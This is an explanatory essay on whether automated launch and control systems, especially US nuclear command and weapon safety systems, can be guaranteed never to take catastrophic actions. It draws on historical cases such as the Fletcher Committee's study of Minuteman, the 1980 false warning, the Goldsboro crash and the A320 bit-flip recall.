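# Can automated control systems be guaranteed never to trigger catastrophic actions?

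## What "never" can mean for an automated launch system

An automated launch system is a chain of sensors, computers, communication links and switches that does some or all of the work between detecting an attack and releasing a weapon. In the United States, people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but machines supply the warning, carry the order and keep the weapon locked until the order arrives. A failure in this chain could lead to a catastrophic action, which is an output, such as a launch or arming command, that causes vast and irreversible harm.

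Engineers can absolutely guarantee that a machine will never take a catastrophic action only if the machine lacks the means to take it. Every other guarantee is either a proof that holds under stated assumptions or an upper limit on a probability. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the instruction that governs the safety and control of US nuclear weapons, requires officials to "prevent" accidental nuclear yield and inadvertent launch. Its glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without implying absolute assurance.

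### Four grades of assurance

People say "never" when they mean any of four claims, and the claims differ greatly in strength.

In the strongest sense, "never" means that the system lacks the means to act. A software fault cannot open a front door that has only a hand-turned bolt, because no motor connects the software to the bolt. The nuclear counterpart is a bomb whose core is kept in a separate container. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the safety devices in American warheads, reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that early US accidents posed no risk of nuclear detonation for this reason. The guarantee did not depend on anyone foreseeing how the aircraft would crash. It lasts only until someone puts the means back, and in the late 1950s designers began to seal the nuclear material into the weapon, partly to make it ready sooner.

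"Never" can also mean that something has been proved impossible under stated assumptions. Railway engineers can prove mathematically that the logic of a signalling system never shows green to two trains on crossing routes. The proof assumes that the track sensors report trains correctly and that the wiring matches the diagram, so the guarantee fails if a sensor misses a train. The equivalent for a launch console would be a proof that its program sends no launch command until it has received a matching code. That proof would assume that the processor runs the program as written and that only authorized people hold the code.

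A bound on probability is weaker in one respect, since it admits that the event can happen. A thief with three guesses at a random four-digit bank card code has a 3 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook, gives much tighter limits for nuclear weapons. The chance of a premature detonation before the arming signals arrive must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike. The United States has nearly 4,000 warheads, and if each only just met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance of at least one premature detonation across the stockpile would be about one in 250,000.

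In its weakest sense, "never" means that the event has not happened so far. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authorisation, as Weaver notes, although dozens have been in accidents. The record alone doesn't show whether this is due to good design or luck.

Officials have often spoken as if they had a stronger guarantee than they did. According to Weaver, military statements after accidents in the 1960s described the chances of a nuclear explosion as "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". These statements rested on a record of no accidental nuclear explosions and some rough estimates. Laboratory staff spoke more cautiously. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that obtains and publishes secret government papers, quotes a senior weapons-laboratory safety official who wanted the public to realise that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot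 ever be really known".

### The chain from sensor to warhead

A launch takes many steps, and "never" means something different at each. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components in the American system, which developed over decades. Observers often call it a patchwork. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes how the components work together when the first sign of trouble is an incoming attack.

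Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines almost immediately. Ground radars can confirm missiles in flight about ten minutes after launch. Warning teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command, and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then state how confident they are that an attack is under way. They look for agreement between two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official name for this practice, "dual phenomenology".

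Only the president can order a launch, and he would have less than ten minutes to decide. Since 2022, official policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing that decision. Once the president has proved his identity with a code, a command centre turns the order into a short encrypted message. Launch crews compare its authentication codes with codes from a locked safe. If they match, the crews unlock and fire the missiles. Land-based missiles could leave within two minutes of the order and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall or disarm them in flight.

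Launching a weapon does not by itself detonate it. The Department of Defense defines arming separately, as readying a weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate its firing system. Many weapons also have a sensor that keeps the arming circuit open until the weapon has undergone the accelerations of a real flight.

Four kinds of failure are easy to confuse until one places them on this chain.

A **false warning** arises at the sensors or in the assessment, when the system reports an attack that is not happening. If the president believes the report and orders retaliation, every later link can work perfectly and the launch will be fully authorised. A rule that forbids launch without proper authority would therefore not prevent it. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) lists this "mistaken" use alongside unauthorised and accidental use as something safeguards have to stop. Better sensors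 cannot remove the risk altogether. A former Joint Staff official told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but that absolute certainty hardly exists.

An **inadvertent launch** is one that no authorised person decided on, for example because a fault in the launch equipment ignites a missile. An **unauthorised launch** is one that someone without authority brings about on purpose. Specialists treat it separately because its remedies are codes, locks and staff vetting rather than sounder circuits. An **accidental detonation** does not require a launch. It can happen to a weapon in a burning aircraft or to a bomb that falls from a disintegrating bomber, as nearly happened at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961.

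The Department of Defense's four safety standards follow much the same divisions. They separately cover nuclear yield from accidents, deliberate launch or arming without proper orders, inadvertent launch or arming, and unauthorised access. The access standard now explicitly covers digital as well as physical means. In the press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, a senior official said that the standards had not substantively changed since 1960, and the department said it updated them because of its growing reliance on digital technology.

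The main defence against the lone insider is the two-person rule, which requires at least two vetted people who understand the task to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to spot a wrong or unauthorised act. Sandia recommended such a rule in an October 1961 report that the National Security Archive has published. On the same principle, bombers got an extra switch, mounted apart from the existing arming control, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intent to release a bomb. Missile crews consist of two officers who turn their keys together, and a squadron's missiles fly only if at least two crews vote to launch.

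The two-person rule makes a single disloyal, confused or careless person much less dangerous. It does not help with a false warning, because two officers who receive a genuine order cannot tell that a sensor was wrong. It also does not apply to the president, who needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, though many people must cooperate to carry it out.

### Why "always" pulls against "never"

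The never requirement is that a catastrophic action not occur unless properly authorised. A controller that does nothing, such as one with its wires cut, meets this requirement perfectly. But nuclear forces are also under an always requirement, which is that the action occur whenever it is properly authorised. The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the pair its usual name, the "always/never" dilemma. Cortino and Murphy apply it to the whole command network as well as to the weapon, and they describe the two aims as opposed.

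The conflict between safety and reliability is partly arithmetic. Suppose that a valid order has to pass through *n* locks, and that each lock sticks one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The order gets through with probability 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 99 per cent for one lock and about 90 per cent for ten. Ten locks also make a wrongful release far less likely, since all ten would have to open by mistake. Each added lock therefore improves safety but reduces reliability. As Weaver puts it, any feature that blocks unauthorised use is another part that could turn the weapon into a dud. In the late 1950s Sandia engineers wanted to add flight-sensing switches to missile warheads, and the Army objected that one more switch would hurt reliability. The engineers also hurt their case by calling the devices "goofproofers", to which Air Force officers replied that they had no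 "goof off" personnel.

Warhead designers can partly avoid this trade-off, because the "always" requirement doesn't apply in the conditions where the "never" requirement is hardest to meet. The Department of Defense distinguishes reliability, which concerns what must work, from safety, which concerns how things fail. It requires high reliability only in normal conditions, but it requires safety in abnormal ones too. A bomb caught in a fuel fire doesn't have to work afterwards, so its designers can let the fire disable it.

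A nuclear command network has to work during and after a nuclear attack, when sensors and communication links are down, so its designers must decide what it should do when no message arrives. In 1958 the US Air Force described a "fail safe" arrangement under which bombers could take off on alert but would not go on to their targets without a specific instruction. This favours "never" over "always", because an enemy who destroys the transmitters also stops the bombers. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, presents the "dead hand", a system meant to ensure a launch even if the leadership has been destroyed, as the extreme preference for "always".

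Even the sensors involve this kind of choice. A warning system that waits for better data produces fewer false alarms but leaves less time to react. According to the Nautilus Institute (2026), which studied a partly declassified Strategic Command instruction, US doctrine for regional missile warning accepts possible false warnings to gain time to alert.

Countries also revisit the balance over time. An independent commission reviewed the American command system in 1990–92. According to Berghofer, its task was to assess both assurance against unauthorised use and timely, reliable execution of authorised orders. There is evidence that its advice led the Navy, in the late 1990s, to add coded control devices to submarine-launched Trident missiles that had already been at sea for years.

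Computer scientists state the same conflict more precisely. In the 1970s Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement on a program. A *safety property* states that nothing bad ever happens, for instance that no launch command occurs without a valid order before it. A violation occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can repair it. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, for instance that every valid order eventually leads to a launch. No finite observation can refute this, because the launch might still come.

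The do-nothing controller satisfies the safety property but fails the liveness property as soon as a valid order arrives. So a proof of the never requirement alone doesn't show that the system works. Military commanders want a launch within minutes, and a requirement with a deadline is, strictly speaking, also a safety property, because the failure is complete when the deadline passes. The two requirements still conflict, since the do-nothing controller now satisfies one safety property by violating another.

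### Three ways an unwanted action can start

Leaving sabotage and disloyalty aside, an automated system can produce an action that nobody wanted in three ways.

A *malfunction* occurs when equipment or software does not behave as intended because of a fault inside it, such as a dead memory chip or a programming error. An *unintended physical interaction* occurs when stray current, impact, heat or contact accidentally acts on a control or circuit. Lightning or a crew member's elbow can cause one. A *false input* is data that misrepresents the world and reaches equipment that is working as designed. For example, a radar may detect a harmless object, and its computer may correctly apply its rules and report a missile.

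Sandia's 1961 report had a similar list: malfunctions, which its engineers "never assumed to be negligible", failures caused by the environment, and accidental and deliberate human acts. The report was about the weapon itself, where false data from distant sensors rarely arises. An accidental human act can affect a machine through physical contact, such as a knock on a switch, or through a false input, such as a properly entered command that the operator did not intend.

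These categories depend on where one draws the boundary of the equipment. Suppose a chip fails in a computer that relays warning data, and the number of incoming missiles changes from 0 to 200. This is a malfunction in the computer, but a false input to the display at the next command post. The display receives a well-formed message and shows 200 missiles, as designed, so inspecting it would reveal no fault. Stray current can cross a boundary in the same way if it reaches a switch at the voltage the switch is built to respond to.

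So engineers can test or prove every unit in the chain separately and still not have shown that the chain is safe. They also need to know what each unit does when a neighbouring unit gives it wrong information. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher sees such an error as the key risk of artificial intelligence for nuclear forces. US policy already bars machines from making the launch decision, but Dumbacher's concern is that AI will feed inaccurate information into the intelligence or command systems that human decision-makers rely on.

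## Malfunctions in hardware, memory and software

Equipment malfunctions either because a sound part goes bad or because the designers made a mistake. When a relay contact wears out, a cable corrodes or a chip fails, engineers call it a random hardware fault, because nobody can predict which part will fail next or when. A design fault can exist even when every part is in perfect condition. It is in every copy of the product from the first day but has no effect until a particular input or coincidence of timing triggers it. Programs do not wear out, so a software fault is always a design fault, although the memory that holds a program can fail at random.

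Only random faults have a natural failure rate. Wear and corrosion affect every copy of a part at a pace that depends on its materials and surroundings. If an engineer runs 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours and two fail, the estimated rate is two failures per million hours of chip operation, which should hold for similar chips in similar conditions. At a constant rate λ, the chance that a chip fails within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λt), or about 1.7 per cent over a year in this example.

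A software design fault makes a program fail every time it receives the triggering input and never without it, so any measured failure rate reflects how often users supply that input. Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026) describes two failures at NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control. In August 2023 NATS received a flight plan containing two separate waypoints with the same name, and both the main system and its backup shut themselves down. NATS called this a "one in 15 million" event, but that figure describes how rare such flight plans are, not how likely the software was to mishandle this one. In September 2026 another part of the software failed, and airlines cancelled 2,000 flights. The failure occurred because a high-priority request interrupted a routine one, and the same interruption a millisecond earlier or later would have been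 harmless.

Engineers can still estimate how often software will fail under a given pattern of use. For air traffic control, last year's flights are a fair guide to next year's. A nuclear launch system has no comparable record of use in a nuclear crisis, when its reliability matters most. Borning (1987) pointed out in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that American officers had never convened the Missile Attack Conference, the highest stage of their warning procedure.

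### The Fletcher Committee and the Minuteman missile

The US Air Force faced this problem in 1961 as it prepared to deploy its Minuteman intercontinental missiles. It planned to put 600 of them in unattended silos, in squadrons of 50, with five underground control centres per squadron. About 1,000 wires ran from each centre, and the same cables carried launch commands, test signals and status reports. A committee under the engineer James Fletcher studied the system's safety and compared a squadron to one big digital computer. Its findings appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), since declassified with some deletions.

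The committee judged the Defense Department's safety directive of June 1960 inadequate for highly automated weapons. The directive dealt mainly with human error and, at most, with simple mechanical failures. In Minuteman, machines had taken over much of the work, and the network could fail in almost too many ways to analyse. Machines also take longer to correct than procedures do. A major design change could need two years of testing, but the directive scheduled most of its safety studies no earlier than 90 days before a weapon entered service. The committee wanted about three years' notice.

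Its engineers examined the mechanical decoder in each silo. The decoder had a wheel that advanced one step for each correct digit of an 18-digit binary code and returned to the start at the first wrong digit. The code had 2^18, or 262,144, possible values, and the engineers estimated that random signals would make the wheel try a new sequence about every tenth of a second. At that rate, the wheel would reach the right code after 7.3 hours on average and would have about an 87 per cent chance of reaching it within 15 hours. The engineers therefore warned that a random electrical signal would "probably trigger a launch" in about 15 hours.

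The calculation assumes that a fault keeps sending random pulses to the decoder and that they get past the electronic checks in front of it. The pulses would need a large current, but the engineers thought a failing power supply might provide one. They noted that a hardware failure could go undetected for a month. The committee suggested making the decoder wait at least a minute after each wrong code, which would lengthen the average time before the fault produced the right code to about six months. Even then, a fault that lasted a month would have roughly a 15 per cent chance of producing it. The committee also wanted crews to monitor the wheel's position at all times and advised against putting missiles on alert without some kind of monitor.

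The engineers rated the protection against an accidental launch of one missile "unsatisfactory" and the protection against the launch of a whole squadron "marginal". Yet the official specifications appear to have allowed one piece of equipment only a 1 in 10^25 probability of causing a launch. The committee replied that probabilities this small "have very little meaning", because the analysts were much more likely to have overlooked the worst failure.

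The committee's objection can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the calculated probability of an accidental launch, ε the chance that the analysts have missed a way for it to happen, and *q* the chance that this missed way leads to a launch. The overall probability is then

P = (1 − ε)p + εq.

If ε and *q* are each one in a thousand, P is about one in a million, whether *p* is 10^−10 or 10^−25. The modern limit is one premature detonation in a billion weapon lifetimes. With *q* still at one in a thousand, analysts could support that limit only if they were 99.9999 per cent sure that they had missed nothing. The committee had fresh evidence that people do miss things, because while studying Minuteman it came across a dangerous defect in the system that alerted the bomber force.

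The committee asked for continuing studies of how the system could fail, including through cross-talk, in which a signal on one wire produces an unwanted signal on another. It also asked for more realistic estimates of failure probability. Its main recommendation, which did not depend on finding every fault, was a separate launch-enable system that would keep each missile unable to fire until a crew sent an enabling order over a different network. Faulty command equipment could then generate a perfect launch code without launching the missile.

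The committee had first considered stationing officers beside every silo with a switch that cut power to the igniter. The Air Force's developers objected that this would double the missile's operating cost over five years, so the committee settled for switches in the control centres. Because of the always requirement, a missile would become enabled if its silo lost the signal that kept it disabled. The designers did not want one explosion at a control centre to put ten missiles out of action. A malfunction in the new network could therefore remove the extra protection, though it could not launch a missile by itself.

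### A failed chip in the warning system

On 3 June 1980 a random fault and a design fault combined in the American warning system. Borning, relying mainly on a Senate investigation, writes that at 1.26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later showed more. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles as well. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the count went from two to zero to 200.

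Investigators traced the problem to one failed chip in a computer that sent warning data from NORAD to the other command posts. The computer constantly tested the lines by sending filler messages in the same format as attack messages, with the number of missiles set to zero. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros.

The chip failed at random, but the effect of the failure depended on the design. The designers had made the test messages look like attack messages and had left out the standard error checks. A 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the message, would miss only about one in 65,000 randomly corrupted messages, if the computer calculated it before the data reached the faulty chip.

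In response to the false count, about 100 B-52 crews started their engines, missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers at the three command posts held a conference. NORAD's own screens showed no attack, the other posts had different numbers, and the raw data from satellites and radars showed no launches, so the officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD left the equipment as it was in the hope of catching the error again. The error recurred three days later, and the bomber crews returned to their aircraft.

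Borning thinks the United States came nowhere near launching its missiles. The officers had time to notice that the computer was wrong, and their procedures required confirmation from an independent set of sensors. But they were also lucky that the fault produced random digits, which made the attack look implausible. A training tape loaded by mistake seven months earlier had shown a realistic attack. A chip that always produced the same believable number would have made the warning harder to dismiss, and the officers would have had to rely more on the sensor data. Borning also warns that officers would be slower to blame the computer during a crisis, and that the Soviet Union might respond to American bombers preparing for take-off.

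### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes. The Air Force denied early press reports that blamed a power failure. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman, who explained that one control centre had apparently tried to communicate in the wrong time slot and "didn't wait to take its turn". The Air Force was still analysing the cause, and his account leaves open whether a component had broken or the equipment had a design fault.

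An error at one centre cut off a whole squadron, the unit that the Fletcher Committee had compared to a single computer. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), quoting a journalist's sources, reports that the crews also lost the alarms for intrusion and for a warhead's separation from its missile. An airborne command post could still have launched the missiles. The crews ended the disruption by isolating the fault, and security forces spent several hours inspecting all 50 sites.

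Nothing in these accounts suggests that the missiles came closer to launching. The failure mainly threatened the "always" requirement, because it removed the usual means of sending an order. But it also weakened protection against unauthorised access until guards reached the silos.

### Bit flips and the A320 recall

Some random faults do not damage the hardware. A high-energy particle, such as a cosmic ray or a neutron, can strike a memory cell or processor and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset, or bit flip. The program may then use a wrong number.

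Bit flips, like other random faults, happen at a measurable rate, though it changes with altitude and solar activity. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an analysis from Belgium's space-weather centre, cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour in each gigabyte of memory aboard aircraft during a strong solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours.

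Whether a bit flip does harm depends on the software and hardware around it. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the safety engineer Daniels (2026) describes how programmers protected the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380. They stored three copies of each critical value, one with every 0 and 1 reversed. If a particle changed one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. Many aircraft also have memory that corrects its own errors, but this does not protect values while they are inside the processor.

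A bit flip is the suspected cause of a sudden drop of the nose on JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet in smooth air, and nothing had commanded the movement. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026) reports that the autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The airline identified the faulty unit as one of the elevator and aileron computers, which turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces.

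On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. European and American regulators ordered airlines to act before each affected aircraft's next normal flight. EASA (2026), the European regulator, said that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only a return to the previous software version, which took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware, as ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix, according to Airbus (2025).

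The fix, a return to older software, suggests that the recall addressed a design fault, because the older program apparently copes better with the same number of particles hitting the aircraft. Daniels suspects that the newer version added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection in software, but he calls this a guess.

Investigators have not established the full cause, and the investigation was still open in May 2026. SIDC says that Airbus reached its explanation by ruling out alternatives with a simulator connected to real aircraft components. SIDC also disputes the emphasis on the Sun and considers a cosmic ray more likely, because no burst of solar particles was under way on 30 October. The US investigators say only that the computer's software design was a possible contributing factor, in preliminary findings that NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces.

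### Malfunction without a full specification

Thales, which made the A320's flight-control computer, said that the computer fully met Airbus's specification and that Thales was not responsible for the software in question, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report. EASA nevertheless refers to a malfunction. Both descriptions can be correct, because whether equipment has malfunctioned depends on what it was supposed to do. The computer may have met its written requirements and still have done something that nobody wanted. Borning saw the same difficulty in nuclear command systems, where reliability depends partly on what the designers should have intended, had they only known.

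The difficulty is greater for a learned component, such as a neural network that looks for missile exhaust in satellite images. Its developers show it many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it gives mostly correct answers, rather than writing rules for recognising a missile. No document specifies the correct answer for every image it could receive.

Some of a neural network's failures are still malfunctions in the ordinary sense. If a bit flip changes a weight, the network is no longer the one that the developers trained and tested. Engineers can detect the change by comparing the stored weights with a reference copy, which requires no knowledge of missiles.

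A neural network can give a wrong answer even when its weights are intact and the processor makes no mistakes. For example, it may classify an image of an unusual cloud as a missile, although no part has broken and no line of code contains the error. The wrong answer may not even violate the requirements. If the developers asked for 99.9 per cent accuracy on a set of test images, they accepted one wrong answer in a thousand.

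One could call every wrong answer a malfunction, since the developers wanted the network to report only real missiles. Engineers could not then identify a malfunction just by inspecting the machine, because they would need to know independently whether a missile was there. Borning warned in 1987 that computers, including the artificial intelligence of the time, typically give no sign that they have exceeded their limits.

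Such an error behaves like a design fault, because every copy of the network contains it and the same image produces the same wrong answer each time. It has no fixed failure rate, because the 99.9 per cent figure applies to the test images, and accuracy could be much lower with a new satellite or during a war. It is also harder to correct than an ordinary software error. Instead of rewriting a faulty instruction, developers have to retrain the network and then check whether the new version makes different mistakes.

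Developers can still write exact rules for the system around the network. For example, they can require that the system never send a launch command without a valid code. Any breach of this rule would clearly be a malfunction.

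## Unintended physical triggers and the barriers against them

Better-made parts do little to prevent unintended physical interactions, because a switch that closes after a torn cable, a fall or a knock is working as designed.

### How stray energy can act as a command

Early American bombs used switches with an air gap between their electrical contacts to keep firing signals away from the detonators. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, explain that small motors operated most of these switches. To arm a bomb, a crew member sent 28 volts from the aircraft's supply down a wire to the motor, which turned the switch from "safe" to "arm". Other wires in the aircraft carried the same voltage. If a crash pressed one of them against the motor's wire, the motor would turn the switch to "arm" just as it did on the crew's order.

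Even without a crash, a crew member could arm the switch by bumping the control or playing with it when bored, according to Weaver. Engineers found several bombs that had flown with the switch on because of shorted wires or human error. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal Sandia film that reports more than 30 inadvertent operations.

An accident can also satisfy the sensors that keep a weapon unarmed until flight, such as barometric switches, which close at a chosen air pressure. These switches work well against a fault on the ground, because a bomb in storage does not undergo the pressure change of a long fall. But if a bomb drops from an aircraft that is breaking up, the pressure around it rises much as it would in an attack.

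Maintenance can also supply stray energy. On 5 December 1964, during an electronics check on a Minuteman missile in South Dakota, someone repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse. The National Security Archive recounts that this fired a small rocket meant to separate the warhead's vehicle from the missile in flight. The vehicle, with its 1.2-megaton warhead, fell 75 feet to the silo floor. A preliminary examination found no sign that any of the warhead's electrical parts had operated. Engineers worried that static electricity from the recovery crane might set something off, so the recovery team lifted the vehicle out in a nylon cargo net.

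Current can also reach the wrong part without a crash, short or broken component. Engineers call this kind of unplanned path a *sneak circuit*. It is a design fault that is present in the wiring from the start, but current flows along the path only when switches or plugs are in a combination that the designers did not consider.

NASA's first attempt to launch a Mercury-Redstone rocket, on 21 November 1960, failed because of a sneak circuit. Two cables were supposed to pull out of the rocket's tail at lift-off, first the one for control signals and then the one that supplied power and an electrical ground. The control cable was slightly too long, so the power cable came out first. For about 29 thousandths of a second the rocket had no ground connection, and current returned by another route, through the relay that shut down the engine. The rocket rose about four inches and settled back on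 its pad. The capsule's equipment then responded to the engine shutdown as it would have at the end of a normal climb, by firing the escape rocket and releasing the parachutes.

Tests of individual components would not have revealed this path, since every component worked. Engineers look for sneak circuits by tracing the routes that current could take through the complete wiring diagram for each combination of switch positions. The work grows quickly as switches are added, because 20 two-position switches have over a million combinations.

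### Goldsboro, 24 January 1961

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. It carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons. Bickelman's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) gives the account of a Sandia engineer who reached the nearby air base that night.

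During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The pilot stayed over the ocean to burn off fuel, but the leak became a rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds in two minutes. Controllers told him to land, but he lost control at about 10,000 feet while checking how the aircraft handled. Five of the eight people on board survived. They reported that the bomb switches had all been at "safe" when they left the aircraft.

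Each bomb had pins that held its arming rods in place, and the rods held back a generator that supplied the bomb's internal power. A pin had to move horizontally to come out, so a bomb falling straight down could not pull out its own pins. The crew needed a way to remove them in a real attack, so a cord ran from the pins to the cockpit. When the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the cord, which pulled out the pins. The cord, installed to meet the always requirement, had defeated the pins that served the never requirement. The Air Force already had a programme to remove these cords.

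The first bomb then went through almost the whole sequence of an actual attack. Its rods came out as it left the aircraft, and the generator started. The barometric switches closed, the timer ran to the end, the parachute opened and both batteries fired. According to a 1987 Sandia review that Wellerstein quotes, a crush switch delivered the firing signal on impact. The arm/safe switch blocked that signal because it had not received the 28-volt signal needed to turn it.

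The second bomb fell faster because its parachute did not open, and it hit the ground before its timer had finished.

| Component | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pins and arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
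| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts broken |

Investigators who dug up the second bomb's switch were shocked to find that its indicator read "arm". Closer examination showed that the impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the inside of the switch, but the contacts had never closed. The 1987 review states that this bomb's conventional explosives detonated. Bickelman, who saw the recovered parts, concluded from their positions that the explosives had not detonated.

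Engineers described the outcome differently. Bickelman reported that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety manager, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Both descriptions fit the first bomb, because the switch worked and the accident had operated nearly everything else. Bickelman also lists a second switch at "safe", in the high-voltage circuit, but credits only the low-voltage one with preventing the detonation. If the second switch would have prevented it alone, the margin was wider than Jones suggested.

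In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an inadvertent detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a bomb needed four separate control mechanisms to operate. The document appears in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). By Jones's count, the first Goldsboro bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall defeated three. Multiplying four small probabilities together would have badly underestimated the risk in such a crash, because the chance of a detonation was roughly the chance that the last switch was already at "arm" or that the crash would turn it. This is why the 30-odd inadvertent operations are so worrying. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told a meeting in 1963 that an explosion had been averted by "literally the failure of two wires to cross".

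### The Walske criteria

Officials had not settled on an acceptable level of risk. Weaver describes an early Defense Department study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. At the second rate, the chance of at least one explosion in 50 years would be about 33 per cent. By the late 1960s, agencies were also calculating different probabilities. Some included the chance of the accident itself, while others assumed the accident had happened, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to all of them.

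Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, ended this confusion in a letter of 14 March 1968. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces the letter's two main limits, which still apply. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal environments, or one in a million per exposure or accident in abnormal environments. Both limits apply to a weapon that has received neither its *prearm signal*, which must come before the final steps of arming and firing, nor any other input except specified ones such as monitoring signals.

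Under a third rule, *one-point safety*, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million if the high explosive detonates from a single point. A normal firing signal sets off the explosive around the core at many points simultaneously, whereas a bullet, a fire or a crash would probably set it off at one. The rule therefore protects against explosions that start without the electrical system. It would not have protected against the danger at Goldsboro, which was a proper firing signal.

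The limit for abnormal environments assumes that the accident has already occurred, so arguing that accidents are rare does not help to meet it. American nuclear weapons were in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. If every weapon had just met the limit, and each accident had exposed one weapon, the chance of at least one detonation in those accidents would have been about one in 31,000. It is less clear whether anyone can test that a weapon meets the limit, and in 1968 Sandia's engineers did not yet realize how little they knew.

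### What the burned boards showed

Engineers in the 1950s and 1960s built large fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of failures could lead to a detonation, and assigned a probability to each step. Many of these probabilities depended on what the engineers believed a fire would do. They assumed that soldered joints would melt and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. Plummer and Greenwood point out that some of these assumptions had no technical basis.

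In the late 1960s a new safety group at Sandia began to burn and crush real components, and the results surprised even the testers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impacts or stray currents could force switches shut. Insulation failed as it charred, because char is largely carbon, which conducts electricity. A short to ground did not reliably disable anything and could cause further damage elsewhere. The group displayed the wreckage in what became known as the "burned board room" to show managers and visiting officials what fire did to parts meant to block current.

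The tests showed that nobody could calculate whether a fire would detonate a bomb, not that it probably would. A fault tree with a false assumption about solder gives a precise result for a system that differs from the real one, and adding detail elsewhere in the tree does not correct the error.

Accidents also combined hazards that designers had considered separately. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing the bombs to severe cold and then intense heat. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) concludes from this accident that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in the same accident, possibly in the worst order. No laboratory could test every order and severity, so the engineers needed a design whose safety did not depend on predicting the accident.

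### Isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence

Sandia responded around 1970 with *Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety*, a set of design principles. Designers concentrated on a few parts that they could understand thoroughly and assumed that everything else might behave in any way. They no longer tried to make every wire and circuit board in the weapon behave safely.

**Isolation** means enclosing the parts essential for a detonation in a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy that could operate them. A closed metal shell does this for lightning and loose power cables, since the current flows around the outside. Because a shell with no opening would also prevent intentional detonation, the designers put a gate in the barrier called the *strong link*, a rugged mechanical switch that blocks this energy until it receives one particular pattern of signals.

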